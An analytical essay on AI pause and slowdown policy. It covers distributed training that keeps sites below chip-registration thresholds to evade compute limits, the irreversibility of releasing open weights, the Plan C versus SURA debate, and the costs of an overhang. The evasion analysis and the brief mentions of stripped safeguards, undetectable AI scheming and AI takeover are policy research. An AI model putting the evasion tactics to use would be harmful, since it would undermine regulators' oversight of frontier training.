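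People who build distributed AI want to do without such sites. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes concentrated compute as the bottleneck that makes AI governable and says that decentralised training "attacks this bottleneck directly". BlockTrain's developers object to that concentration because it gives a few companies control of AI, but inspectors also depend on it.

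### Training below the reporting threshold

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two often confused terms: distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates chips at many sites, and decentralised training, in which a community contributes the chips and nobody is in charge. A court can question and fine the managers of a company that coordinates its own sites, but a community network may have nobody who can switch it off. No network was that decentralised when the paper was written. Covenant-72B's participants still exchanged their changes through Cloudflare, which a regulator could have pressured. Several projects aim to remove such points of control.

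Regulators can set a threshold for the operations used to train a model, for the size of a cluster of chips, or for both. The strictest proposal is the treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would monitor training above 10^22 operations and prohibit it above 10^24. Owners would also have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated a well-funded developer that tries to evade the rules by keeping every site below that size and linking the sites by ordinary broadband.

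In his simulation, the developer could exceed the treaty's 10^24 limit with less than $2 million of hardware. It would need about $31 million to exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and $3.8 billion to exceed the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. At 10^25, training this way costs about three times as much as using a single cluster, so companies have little reason to do it unless they are trying to avoid a rule.

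Rahman's conclusion that such a developer could match current frontier models seems too strong. He estimates that spreading 10^26 operations over so many small sites would produce a model only as good as one trained centrally with about 2 × 10^25, roughly the amount used for GPT-4. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much. He considers his measure of quality too harsh in some cases, and GPT-4's compute can train a much better model now than it could in 2023. But he extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to runs with up to 250 times as many. His result for the 10^24 limit is better supported, because Covenant-72B openly reached about half that amount.

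Rahman's ratings of the countermeasures favour looking for chips and people over looking for internet traffic:

| Countermeasure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Registration threshold for memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
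| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

A chip registry works well because training at many small sites takes more chips in total than training at one. Whistleblowers matter because every site needs people to install and repair its equipment, and any of them could report it. Inspectors who find one site may also find evidence of the others. Traffic monitoring works poorly because most traffic is encrypted and the sites need no more bandwidth than many households.

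Existing rules define a large cluster only by its processing speed. Rahman's memory threshold would close this gap by also requiring registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 GB. He estimates that an evader would then need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model and would pay about 50% more to reach 10^25 operations. Evasion would still be possible, but many more people would know about it.

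Location checks need features that current chips lack. Engineers can't add these features to most of those chips, so the gap will last as long as the chips remain useful. Rahman also doubts that any single measure would stop a determined state. An agreement with China would therefore need to combine several measures.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training within a decade. It also discusses the view of Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. His objection is stronger against a rule meant to cover every training run above 10^24 operations than against a slowdown of the leading companies. As Kryś and colleagues point out, those companies can adopt any new training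 method themselves and will still benefit from having the most chips, so the largest runs should stay detectable the longest.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Inspectors can't prevent the misuse of a published model by finding training runs, because its users don't have to train anything. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, developers who release weights permanently lose the ability to monitor users, ban them, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but people with the weights can often undo that easily. When AISI tested two open-weight Chinese models on hacking tasks, the safeguards hardly hindered the testing.

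A waiting period can also fail if the developer publishes its model's weights. Suppose a law bars a developer from using its new model in capabilities research for 90 days, but the developer publishes the weights on the first day. Rivals can immediately use the model in their own research, unless the law also restricts research with other companies' models. The simplest fix is to forbid publication until the 90 days are over. A cap on a company's research compute is less vulnerable, because it applies whichever model the company uses.

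Governments that control chips keep some control over an open model after its release. Kryś and colleagues note that few people can afford the hardware to run a large open model at scale. A swarm as big as the one that attacked Hugging Face would need a lot of chips, which a government might find and switch off. But a single attacker needs far fewer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, working from fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. Epoch AI has found that models small enough for consumer chips match frontier performance within a year.

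Scher and colleagues conclude that governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to control its use as well as further training. For models without dangerous capabilities, it is partly an advantage that releasing the weights can't be undone. AISI points out that a hospital can safely build its systems on a model that nobody can change or discontinue, and that some safety research requires access to the weights.

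### When only the frontier slows down

If open-weight developers keep their pace, slowing the frontier shrinks the adaptation buffer, which is already short. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In hacking, it matched a model from February. AISI estimated that open models lag by 4 to 7 months in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated a hacking lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* cites some tests that suggest a longer lag, including a reasoning test on which a Kimi model was ten months behind.

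Suppose the lag is six months when a slowdown begins. It helps to measure capability in months of normal progress and to assume that:

- frontier companies drop to half speed, about what a 15% research cap might achieve;
- open-weight developers, the followers, carry on at full speed and release each model as soon as they finish it;
- progress is otherwise steady, and the followers have enough chips.

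After t months, the frontier has advanced by t/2 months of normal progress and the followers by t. A capability that appears at the frontier in month t therefore reaches open models 6 − t/2 months later. Defenders get six months' notice of a capability that appears on the first day, three months' notice of one that appears in month 6, and none by month 12. After that, the followers are ahead, and the rule slows companies that are no longer at the frontier. If the frontier companies stopped completely, the followers would catch up in six months.

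If followers progress independently of the frontier, slowing the frontier gives defenders no extra time to prepare for misuse. For example, suppose frontier developers would normally reach a capability in month 6, and followers would reach it in month 12 with or without the slowdown. The slowdown then deprives defenders of the six months in which they could have used the stronger model first.

The result is quite different if followers learn mainly from frontier models and match each one six months after its release. For the first six months, they copy models from before the slowdown and keep their full speed, and then they drop to half speed. The same capability reaches open models in month 18, and defenders still get six months with it. The table also includes followers whose speed is halfway between those of copiers and independent developers.

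| What happens | Frontier reaches the capability | Open models reach it | Defenders' head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| Frontier slows, followers work independently | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |
| Frontier slows, half of followers' progress is copying | Month 12 | Month 14 | 2 months |
| Frontier slows, followers only copy | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
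| Everyone drops to half speed at once | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |

Test scores could mislead a regulator. If followers only copy, after a year their scores trail by three months' worth of normal progress instead of six. They would seem to be catching up, but defenders would have the same head start. Regulators should therefore track how long followers take to match each frontier model, as well as the difference in scores.

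Real followers probably both copy the frontier and make progress on their own. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the simplest explanation for the model's results is that its developer, Z.ai, is very good at its work and has had years of practice. But the industry letter in favour of open models, in a passage Willison quotes, defends distillation as a widely used technique. The falling lag that AISI measured fits either explanation. If half of the followers' progress comes from copying, defenders still lose four of their six months when the frontier slows to half speed.

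The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the US government to help companies prevent distillation. This could help a great deal in the mixed case. If copying provided half of the followers' progress and the government stopped all copying from the start, the followers would fall to half speed too, and defenders would get 12 months. That assumes followers couldn't replace copying with their own research, though they would certainly try.

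### Ways to combine openness with a slowdown

The simplest compromise is to limit only the largest training runs. A limit of 10^25 operations would allow Covenant-72B, Marin's new model and Switzerland's Apertus, but it would also allow some of the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, slightly less than Apertus. No limit based on compute could have stopped Kimi K2.5 and allowed Apertus. This compromise therefore leaves the followers uncontrolled, and defenders lose time, as in the example.

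A fixed limit on training compute also weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that these methods have historically become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^24 FLOP within two years to cover the same capabilities, and public projects the size of Apertus and Marin would then need permission too.

IFP proposes a narrower slowdown, limited to automated AI research that crosses a threshold of severe risk. Companies would move resources from that research to safety, society's defences and wider use of existing AI. This would spread the use of AI but not the ability to build it. It would also require someone to set the thresholds well.

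#### Holding back the weights

Developers could delay releasing their models' weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026 to complete safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. By mid-October, Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking, so the delay apparently lasted at most about two months.

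In the worked example, the delay would have to grow over time to preserve a six-month head start. Independent followers would have to hold back a capability from month 6 for three months and one from month 12 for six months. Users of open models would give up that much progress, and a single developer who published early would undo everyone else's restraint. American rules don't yet help, because the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly leaves out open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

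A delay is more useful if defenders can use the model in the meantime. Z.ai gave selected security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. But the selected partners may not include a company that doesn't expect an attack. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues for wider access, saying that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. The slow patching after Glasswing supports Papadatos on timing, but it also shows that a short list of partners leaves out many of the people who have to make repairs.

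#### Sharing the power to approve large runs

Governments could keep the largest runs in a few visible data centres but divide the authority to approve them. Buterin's chip-signing scheme already divides it among three institutions, and a similar scheme could apply only to large training runs. The error rates depend heavily on how many institutions must agree. In an invented example, suppose each institution independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a safe run and a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous one. If all three must agree, they approve 0.1% of dangerous runs but block 27% of safe ones. If two are enough, they make each kind of mistake 2.8% of the time. The protection is weaker if political pressure causes the institutions to make the same mistake.

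This seems the most promising compromise, because inspectors know where to look and no company decides alone. It gives up the freedom to train a large model without asking anyone, which many supporters of decentralised training care about most. Covenant could still let anybody with the hardware join, but only below the limit.

#### Checking compliance without reading secrets

Owners of chips might accept inspection more readily if they didn't have to reveal their data, weights or research. Special hardware could report only whether chips were training or running a model, and how much computation they did. A university, for example, could then prove to a rival country that it was obeying a limit.

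Nobody has this working at the necessary scale. IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry to develop the tools and build a fully verifiable data centre. Until such tools exist, Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to large clusters, and AI Frontiers proposes that they also question employees. Small holders of chips would have to give up much of their privacy or wait for better hardware. Even perfect reports would cover only the machines that owners declare, so governments would still need a chip registry and whistleblowers to find the rest.

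### Closed models and closed research

Supporters of open weights reply that all these arrangements leave someone else in charge of the best models. Buterin doesn't want a small group in one country deciding who will be a "second-class, first-class and business-class citizen". More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed the letter supporting open weights, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Some of them sell the chips and cloud services used to run open models, but that commercial interest doesn't make the worry about power wrong.

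IFP shares part of this worry, although it supports targeted pacing. A company that automates its research could keep models for itself that are much better than anything the public can use. A slowdown that restricted releases but not internal use would widen that gap. This is a good reason to limit internal use as well, but a weaker reason to publish a model with dangerous skills, because attackers would get it too. Astral Codex Ten reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so governments may soon have to decide how to handle such releases.

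Scher and colleagues also fear concentrated power but draw the opposite conclusion. They think control over superintelligence could fall to between one and ten people on the current path, and that a halt would give governments time to prevent this. They would restrict research as well as compute, because better algorithms would force inspectors to monitor ever smaller clusters. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a threshold of 16 chips would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, and eventually home computers would be dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven.

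They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They would keep the restrictions narrow and enforce them through interviews and whistleblowers, since they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But even narrow restrictions would probably cover work on methods such as DiLoCo, and Marin could hardly keep publishing its experiments.

The longer a government wants the slowdown to last, the more of this it needs. In a year, the 16-chip threshold would fall to about five chips, and a government that mainly wanted to slow the largest companies could probably leave research unrestricted. A halt lasting decades would almost certainly require limits on research, which would end much of the open development that distributed AI relies on.

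## A trusted leader or a wide spread of power

A halt lasting decades would need an agreement among governments, which may never come. In the autumn of 2026, longtime allies in debates about AI safety argued over who should hold advanced AI without such an agreement. Scott Alexander and Vitalik Buterin both favour some kind of worldwide slowdown, but if there isn't one, Alexander would rely on a few careful companies and Buterin would spread power among many holders.

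### Plan C

In "Against SURA", published on 31 October, Alexander says his first choice is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. People would use the time to study alignment, make humans more intelligent or strengthen the pause so that it could last indefinitely. He calls this Plan A, but he uses the label more broadly than the AI Futures Project does, to include the stricter Plan S.

Plan C, his backup for a world where the race continues, has four steps:

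1. Companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as they can of those that don't.
2. On the brink of superintelligence, the careful companies pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts.
3. They "burn the lead" on alignment research, using AI that is nearly superintelligent.
4. Just before a less careful rival overtakes them, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned.

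The length of the pause depends on who is in front and how far ahead they are. Two careful companies with a joint lead of two months, for example, could pause for only two months. Alexander calls the plan dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world that can't agree to a pause in time.

A global pause needs public awareness, educated politicians and technology for verifying a treaty, while Plan C needs careful companies in the lead, with good alignment teams and the will to stop. According to Alexander, people worried about AI mostly prepared for Plan C until about 2023, when ChatGPT made the public take notice and a global pause began to look more achievable. He thinks they have since swung too far toward a pause, and that some would ruin Plan C to improve the odds of a pause slightly or not at all.

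His main target is SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the call to stop regardless of what rivals do. He describes it as applying to countries as well as companies, and as saying that even alignment researchers should resign from a company they think is better than its competitors. Irving calls SURA a strawman, but a company that resumed work after Irving's conditional pause would still have to decide what to do with its lead, so the argument over Plan C matters even if he is right.

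Plan C has some support from economics. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that monitoring and delays are expensive, so a company can afford them only if it is ahead and has some market power. He expects companies to take more risks if the leaders pause now and lose that position. Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsors his post, though he says his views are independent of the company.

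### Buterin's objections

Buterin replied on 28 November with "Contra Scott on SURA", which argues largely from Alexander's own earlier essays. One of them distinguished symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for anyone, from asymmetric weapons, such as honest debate, which work better for people who are right because good evidence favours their side.

Buterin starts from a rule he traces to Kant and the Golden Rule: act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test. Chips and fast research help whoever has them, so a lead is a symmetric weapon. If every company that considers itself careful tries to extend its lead, they all speed up and none gains time to pause. Buterin concludes that Plan C is functionally the same as an openly domineering race to win, even though its supporters are much more thoughtful.

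Alexander has a good answer to part of this. His full rule is to seek a mutual pause and race only if others refuse. If everyone followed it, everyone would accept the pause. But each company decides for itself whether the others have refused, and a company that profits from being ahead has a reason to decide that they have.

Plan C also requires somebody to judge which companies deserve to lead, and Buterin doubts that people can make such judgements with enough confidence. He quotes a Chinese podcast about a bitter dispute among Bitcoin's users over the size of its blocks of transactions. The podcast describes tragedy as two right things colliding until one of them dies. He suspects that the average human conflict is like this, so someone who is sure of being on the good side may be attacking people with equally good reasons to feel sure. A company's belief that it is the most careful is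 also unreliable, because if five companies each believe this, at least four of them are wrong.

His remaining objection is about who would receive the benefits. He writes that most of humanity under Plan C would be in a position similar to that of people outside Europe in the nineteenth century, who lacked industry when their opponents had it. The winning company might promise to share its medicines and income, but nobody else would have an enforceable claim to them, because no court could be sure of compelling the owner of a superintelligence. Buterin sympathizes with open-weight developers in China and elsewhere, and finds it hard to take the label "distillation attackers" seriously.

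He thinks AI intellectuals in the San Francisco Bay Area have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. Roughly, they used to look for terms most people could accept, and now they want a small group to win on everyone's behalf. His alternative, which includes the transparent sandbox, combines open models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and shared oversight. It would give people outside the leading companies something to bargain with, since they would already hold models and defences of their own.

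Shared oversight is the weak point of his alternative because it needs some international cooperation, and the premise of this discussion is that such cooperation has failed. Open models and better defences don't need that cooperation, so they could go ahead anyway.

### When a bargain fails

Alexander answered Buterin on X within days, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of his reply. He says he favours bargains that benefit everyone, so he prefers a pause by all governments and companies or, failing that, one among the most careful companies. He accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree, but he never suggested that people who try their hardest to strike a bargain and fail should press the better side to surrender.

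He offers four analogies. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out midway through a race. He thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask Ukraine to lay down its arms. He would like every country to disarm, but wouldn't ask one to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. And he hates Twitter but stays on it, because bad people would dominate it if the good ones left.

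Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, thinks these comparisons leave out the main problem, which is that the better side is building the same dangerous thing. In one of his own analogies, drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. He asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a social network is so addictive that its users are dying, and a rival builds an equally deadly network, planning to make it safe once everyone has joined.

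Pace's objection is good, because Ukraine wouldn't destroy the world by winning. But the Mexican government in his example can stop both groups. A government that could stop all the AI companies wouldn't need Plan C, and Alexander would also want it to stop them all. Pace's social network example is a closer match, since nobody in it can shut down both networks. Whether to join the second network depends on how much less deadly it is likely to be.

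A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a careful leader's superintelligence has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless rival's has a 50% chance, and a global pause would lower the risk to 10%. If the leader keeps racing, there is a 20% chance of a global pause anyway, so the total risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%. If the leader stops and no global pause follows, the rival builds the system instead. Stopping therefore reduces the total risk only if it raises the chance of a global pause from 20% to more than 60%.

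Now suppose the careful leader is only slightly safer than its rival, with a 45% chance of catastrophe. The total risk from racing is then 38%, and stopping is better if it raises the chance of a global pause to just over 30%.

There is very little evidence on how much safer the leader would be. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long and mostly critical post, grants that Anthropic's current models are obviously better aligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's. That counts in Anthropic's favour, but a chatbot's good behaviour is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

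Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and that many good futures would be reached through Plan C. He considers this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks most efforts help both plans to some extent. He thinks extreme versions of SURA could damage Plan C, but he expects, without being sure, that reasonable ones would help even there. He also argues that racing uses up time. A leader that races brings the danger closer and leaves negotiators less time to arrange a pause. The calculation above leaves out this effect, which counts in favour of stopping.

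The same uncertainty applies to resignations. Mowshowitz thinks people who quit and sound the alarm obviously make a difference. Daniel Kokotajlo is probably the best example. He left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly, and later helped write the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence. But a company that loses only its most worried employees may become less careful. The case for leaving is therefore stronger for people who work on capabilities than for alignment researchers. SURA, as Alexander defines it, doesn't distinguish between the two.

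SURA also relies on the public, while Plan C relies on insiders. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, says some people treat the public like a wild god that would be risky to awaken. She disagrees, and thinks the stakes of overregulating AI are tiny compared with those of underregulating it. If she is right, the careful companies have less reason to keep their decisions to themselves.

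### What it takes to spend a lead on safety

Plan C can work only if the careful companies have a lead they can give up. CA23 thinks Anthropic is following a version of the plan and expects it to end up less than a month ahead. The earlier comparison with Chinese models suggested that the leading American companies together have a lead of about six months. If OpenAI and Google paused alongside Anthropic, the careful companies' lead could therefore grow from less than a month to about six months, provided that no other American company was closer behind than the Chinese developers. Plan C therefore depends on competitors cooperating, though fewer of them than a global pause would need.

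The leaders also have to prevent theft. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how, in July, the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. They used Claude tools and reached the company's internal code, where they left a harmless proposed change as proof. If a small company can do this, a state's intelligence service can probably do much more. A thief who took an automated AI researcher just before the planned pause would eliminate the lead that the careful companies need in order to pause. Harjas concludes that America shouldn't let its companies push the frontier until they can resist such attacks. At a minimum, a company planning to follow Plan C should treat security as part of its alignment work.

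Even with a secure lead, the company has to be willing to give it up. Amodei acknowledges that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and says Anthropic has tried to start a race to the top by competing on safety. According to CA23, Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. It also showed some restraint when it halted some training after the July incident and kept Mythos Preview from the public. But a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one, so withholding Mythos Preview is weak evidence that Anthropic would stop research when it had the most to lose by stopping.

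Some people inside the industry doubt that companies can stop themselves. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who says that whatever their original goal, "organizations converge to bringing it about faster". It also quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who says some people in the field want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. Although these are impressions rather than measurements, they are a good reason to have companies write down in advance what would trigger the pause, and to let outside evaluators report whether the companies kept their word.

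It is also hard to know when the work is finished. Decker argues that nobody will ever be certain that an AI isn't secretly scheming, because people would have to rely on other AIs to check it, and those might be scheming too. He uses this as an argument against a pause, which he thinks would never end. But the uncertainty is at least as much of a problem for Plan C, in which the company releases its system when rivals are about to catch up, whether or not the alignment team is satisfied. Decker is less worried because he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's fear of a dangerous swarm within 6 to 12 months.

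Finally, someone has to decide what the superintelligence does after its release. CA23 expects Anthropic to gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive action that would end the danger from other AI. If that worked, the company or its AI would have more power than any government. Mowshowitz thinks none of the leading companies has a better plan than letting AI take charge, even though most of their leaders don't want that. When Axios reported in November that some at Anthropic favoured surrendering some decisions to superintelligent AI, Amodei rejected the accusation, and Mowshowitz found this answer consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Keeping humans in charge doesn't settle which humans. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), Herd and cousin_it largely came to agree about where effort should go, but they had persuaded each other much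 less in an earlier debate about the risks of powerful AI that obeys one person or a few.

### How slowing down can concentrate power

Critics of the companies suspect that a slowdown would put power in the same few hands even without Plan C. Tursor (2026), in *[A Necessary Abomination] Freeze the Board*, a polemical blog post, argues that the leading companies want to freeze the race just as new technology threatens their position. Smaller models are beating the largest ones at specialised work, researchers are learning to train on scattered hardware, and governments are building their own AI infrastructure.

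Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the idea that warnings about AI risk are a corporate scheme to have competitors banned. Many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and experts outside the industry are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. This evidence is persuasive about motives, but a rule that sincere people propose for good reasons can still protect incumbents.

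The effect of a cap on capabilities research depends largely on which companies it covers. Suppose a leading company has 100 units of compute, a challenger has 10, and each uses 66% for capabilities research. The leader's research then gets ten times as much compute as the challenger's. Capping the share at 15% for both leaves the ratio at ten to one, as Tursor fears. Capping only the leader cuts it to 15 units against 6.6, or about 2.3 to one. Fixed compliance requirements burden the challenger more. If audits and record-keeping take one unit of compute from each company, the leader loses 1% of its total and the challenger loses 10%.

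California's SB 27 would apply only to the biggest spenders on frontier research, so it would probably help challengers. A low worldwide limit on training would stop challengers from catching up and give a good deal of power to whoever enforced it. Plan C would concentrate power the most, because the careful companies can pause only as long as their rivals are behind. Giving the leaders six months for alignment requires everyone else to be six months behind, but distributed AI requires the others to catch up, so no slowdown can fully achieve both goals.

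### How many holders would be safest

Spreading power makes a world takeover less likely but a catastrophe such as a pandemic more likely. If five organisations have equally powerful AI, any one of them would have to defeat the other four to take over the world. But if each could start a pandemic, by accident or on purpose, there are five possible sources instead of one.

The table combines the two risks over ten years, again with invented numbers. The assumed chance that any holder seizes lasting control is 20% with a single holder, 2% with five who check one another, and negligible with fifty. Each row uses a different yearly chance that a given holder causes some other catastrophe.

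| Yearly chance of catastrophe from each holder | One holder | Five holders | Fifty holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 41% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 21% | 7% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 20% | 2% | 5% |

If each holder is very dangerous, as supporters of Plan C roughly fear, a single holder is the least bad choice. If good defences make each holder much less dangerous, a few holders are far safer than one. Fifty holders are never the best choice with these numbers, though they are safer than a single holder in the last row. An open-weight model may have millions of holders, so publishing it is safe only if each of them can do very little harm, which is why Buterin's distributed defences matter so much to the rest of his alternative.

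The table assumes that holders fail independently. If all five ran copies of the same model, a single flaw could affect them all at once, and they would be little check on one another. Different models from different developers would be safer, even if some were slightly worse.

A wide spread of power also depends on nobody pulling ahead. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, hopes that well-aligned AIs can stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that advantage to keep them too weak to endanger the world. According to Mowshowitz, who praises Barak's post, this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. If that is right, a wide spread of power needs pacing as much as Plan C does.

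Holders also have to see enough of what the others are doing. Otherwise they face the problem of hidden projects, which a commenter raised about the AI Futures Project's plan. Nuclear weapons are an encouraging precedent in some ways, since nine states have them and none has used one in war since 1945. But missiles and enrichment plants are much easier to find than a copied file, and a state usually knows who fired a missile at it.

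Even a stable balance might not last. Dai suggests in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that the nature of advanced AI, or of the economy that follows it, may favour concentrated power, and that there may be no good solution without a pause of several decades. One possible reason is that rulers today can't completely ignore the soldiers, officials and taxpayers they need, whereas a ruler with enough AI might need hardly anyone. This is speculative, but it is a problem for both Plan C and Buterin's alternative.

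Other parts of the dispute are easier to investigate. The July attack on Hugging Face is one serious incident at one company, far too little evidence to show whether the yearly risk from each holder is closer to 1% or 0.01%. Companies could start to narrow that range by reporting every near miss to outside evaluators.

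## What a delay costs and when to end it

Reports of near misses would take years to accumulate, and waiting for them has drawbacks too. During a delay, chips and research ideas pile up, patients go without treatments that better AI might have found, and companies still owe money on their data centres. These drawbacks depend largely on what the delay covers and how it ends.

### How an overhang builds up

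Suppose a government halts for two years all training runs larger than today's largest, but factories keep making chips. If the compute available for a training run doubles every year, the first run after the halt can be four times as large as today's largest. Without the halt, developers would have trained a model with twice today's compute after the first year, and people would have had a year to find its faults before the next doubling.

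Training methods also improve during a delay. Scher and colleagues estimated that these methods become three times as efficient each year. If researchers keep up that pace with small experiments, each chip does nine times as much after two years. Combined with a fourfold increase in computing power, this makes the first run after the delay equivalent to one 36 times larger than the last run before it. If researchers work at half speed because they can't test ideas at full scale, methods improve only threefold over the two years and the jump is 12-fold.

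Without a halt, chips and methods together would have multiplied effective compute by six each year. The table's last column uses that rate to show how far AI remains behind its original path after the first new run.

| What the two-year halt covers | Growth in chips | Gain from methods | First run afterwards | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs, with research at full speed | 4 times | 9 times | 36 times larger | None |
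| Training runs, with research at half speed | 4 times | 3 times | 12 times larger | About 7 months |
| Training runs and all research | 4 times | None | 4 times larger | About 15 months |
| Training runs, research and growth in the chip supply | None | None | Same size | 24 months |

The top row shows why briefly postponing a pretraining run gains so little time in Lifland's model. A halt on training alone still delays capabilities that would have arrived during it, so one due in month 6, for example, would arrive in month 24. But one due just after month 24 would hardly be late, and people would have no experience with the models in between.

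David Krueger, a University of Montreal professor who founded the advocacy group Evitable, wants a pause to cover hardware. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), he argues that stopping AI is possible but requires targeting the chips. A chip limit removes much of the overhang but is slow to reverse, because a factory that stops making AI chips may lose staff and suppliers. Letting manufacturers replace worn-out chips without adding to the total would be less disruptive.

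Some people think the danger of an overhang is exaggerated. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a LessWrong post, argues that taking humans out of AI research would speed up progress far more than spare chips would. That may be true, but automated researchers also run on chips, so a large stockpile would make them faster still. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra, a contributor to Anima Labs, argues that progress has been gradual because every improvement brings new problems to solve. If so, a developer that tried to jump 36-fold would probably run into several of those problems at once. Carlsmith worries more that a sudden release of built-up progress could harm a society that had not adapted to it.

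A regulator could prevent the jump by lifting the limit in stages, but this could take longer than the halt itself. If effective compute could grow only sixfold a year after the halt, the limit would never catch up, because the unused stock would grow just as fast. If it could grow 12-fold a year, developers would need about five years to use up the 36-fold overhang from a two-year halt.

### What people go without

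To estimate how many deaths a delay would cause, researchers need to know how many people a disease kills each year, what share of those deaths better AI would prevent, and how much later the treatment would arrive. If a disease kills a million people a year and AI would prevent half of those deaths, delaying the treatment by a year would lead to 500,000 more deaths. The share is the hardest to estimate. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But delaying AI by a year doesn't always delay a cure by a year. If laboratories already have more promising drugs than they can test, a better model would mostly add to the number waiting to be tested.

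Economists can do a similar calculation with income. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes the optimistic assumption that transformative AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year. If growth would otherwise be 3%, a one-year delay makes income about 21% lower at every later date while the boom lasts (1 − 1.03/1.30). Despite a loss that large, in the paper's baseline a planner acting for everyone's benefit would develop the technology only if the one-off risk of extinction were below 0.28%. If the risk kept rising as people got richer, the planner would never develop it.

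*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. In the paper's simplest model, people have about 40 years left on average, but could live about 1,400 if superintelligence kept their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Developing it then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

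The thresholds differ so much because the two papers are based on different value judgments. The economists' planner cares about future generations and places less value on each increase in income as people get richer. Bostrom chooses to count only people alive today and assumes they could gain centuries of life. He says in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that choosing a timeline would require considering other important factors. High risks are still often acceptable in his more complex models, which allow for safety progress and for extra years being worth less. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds such accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he turns 65.

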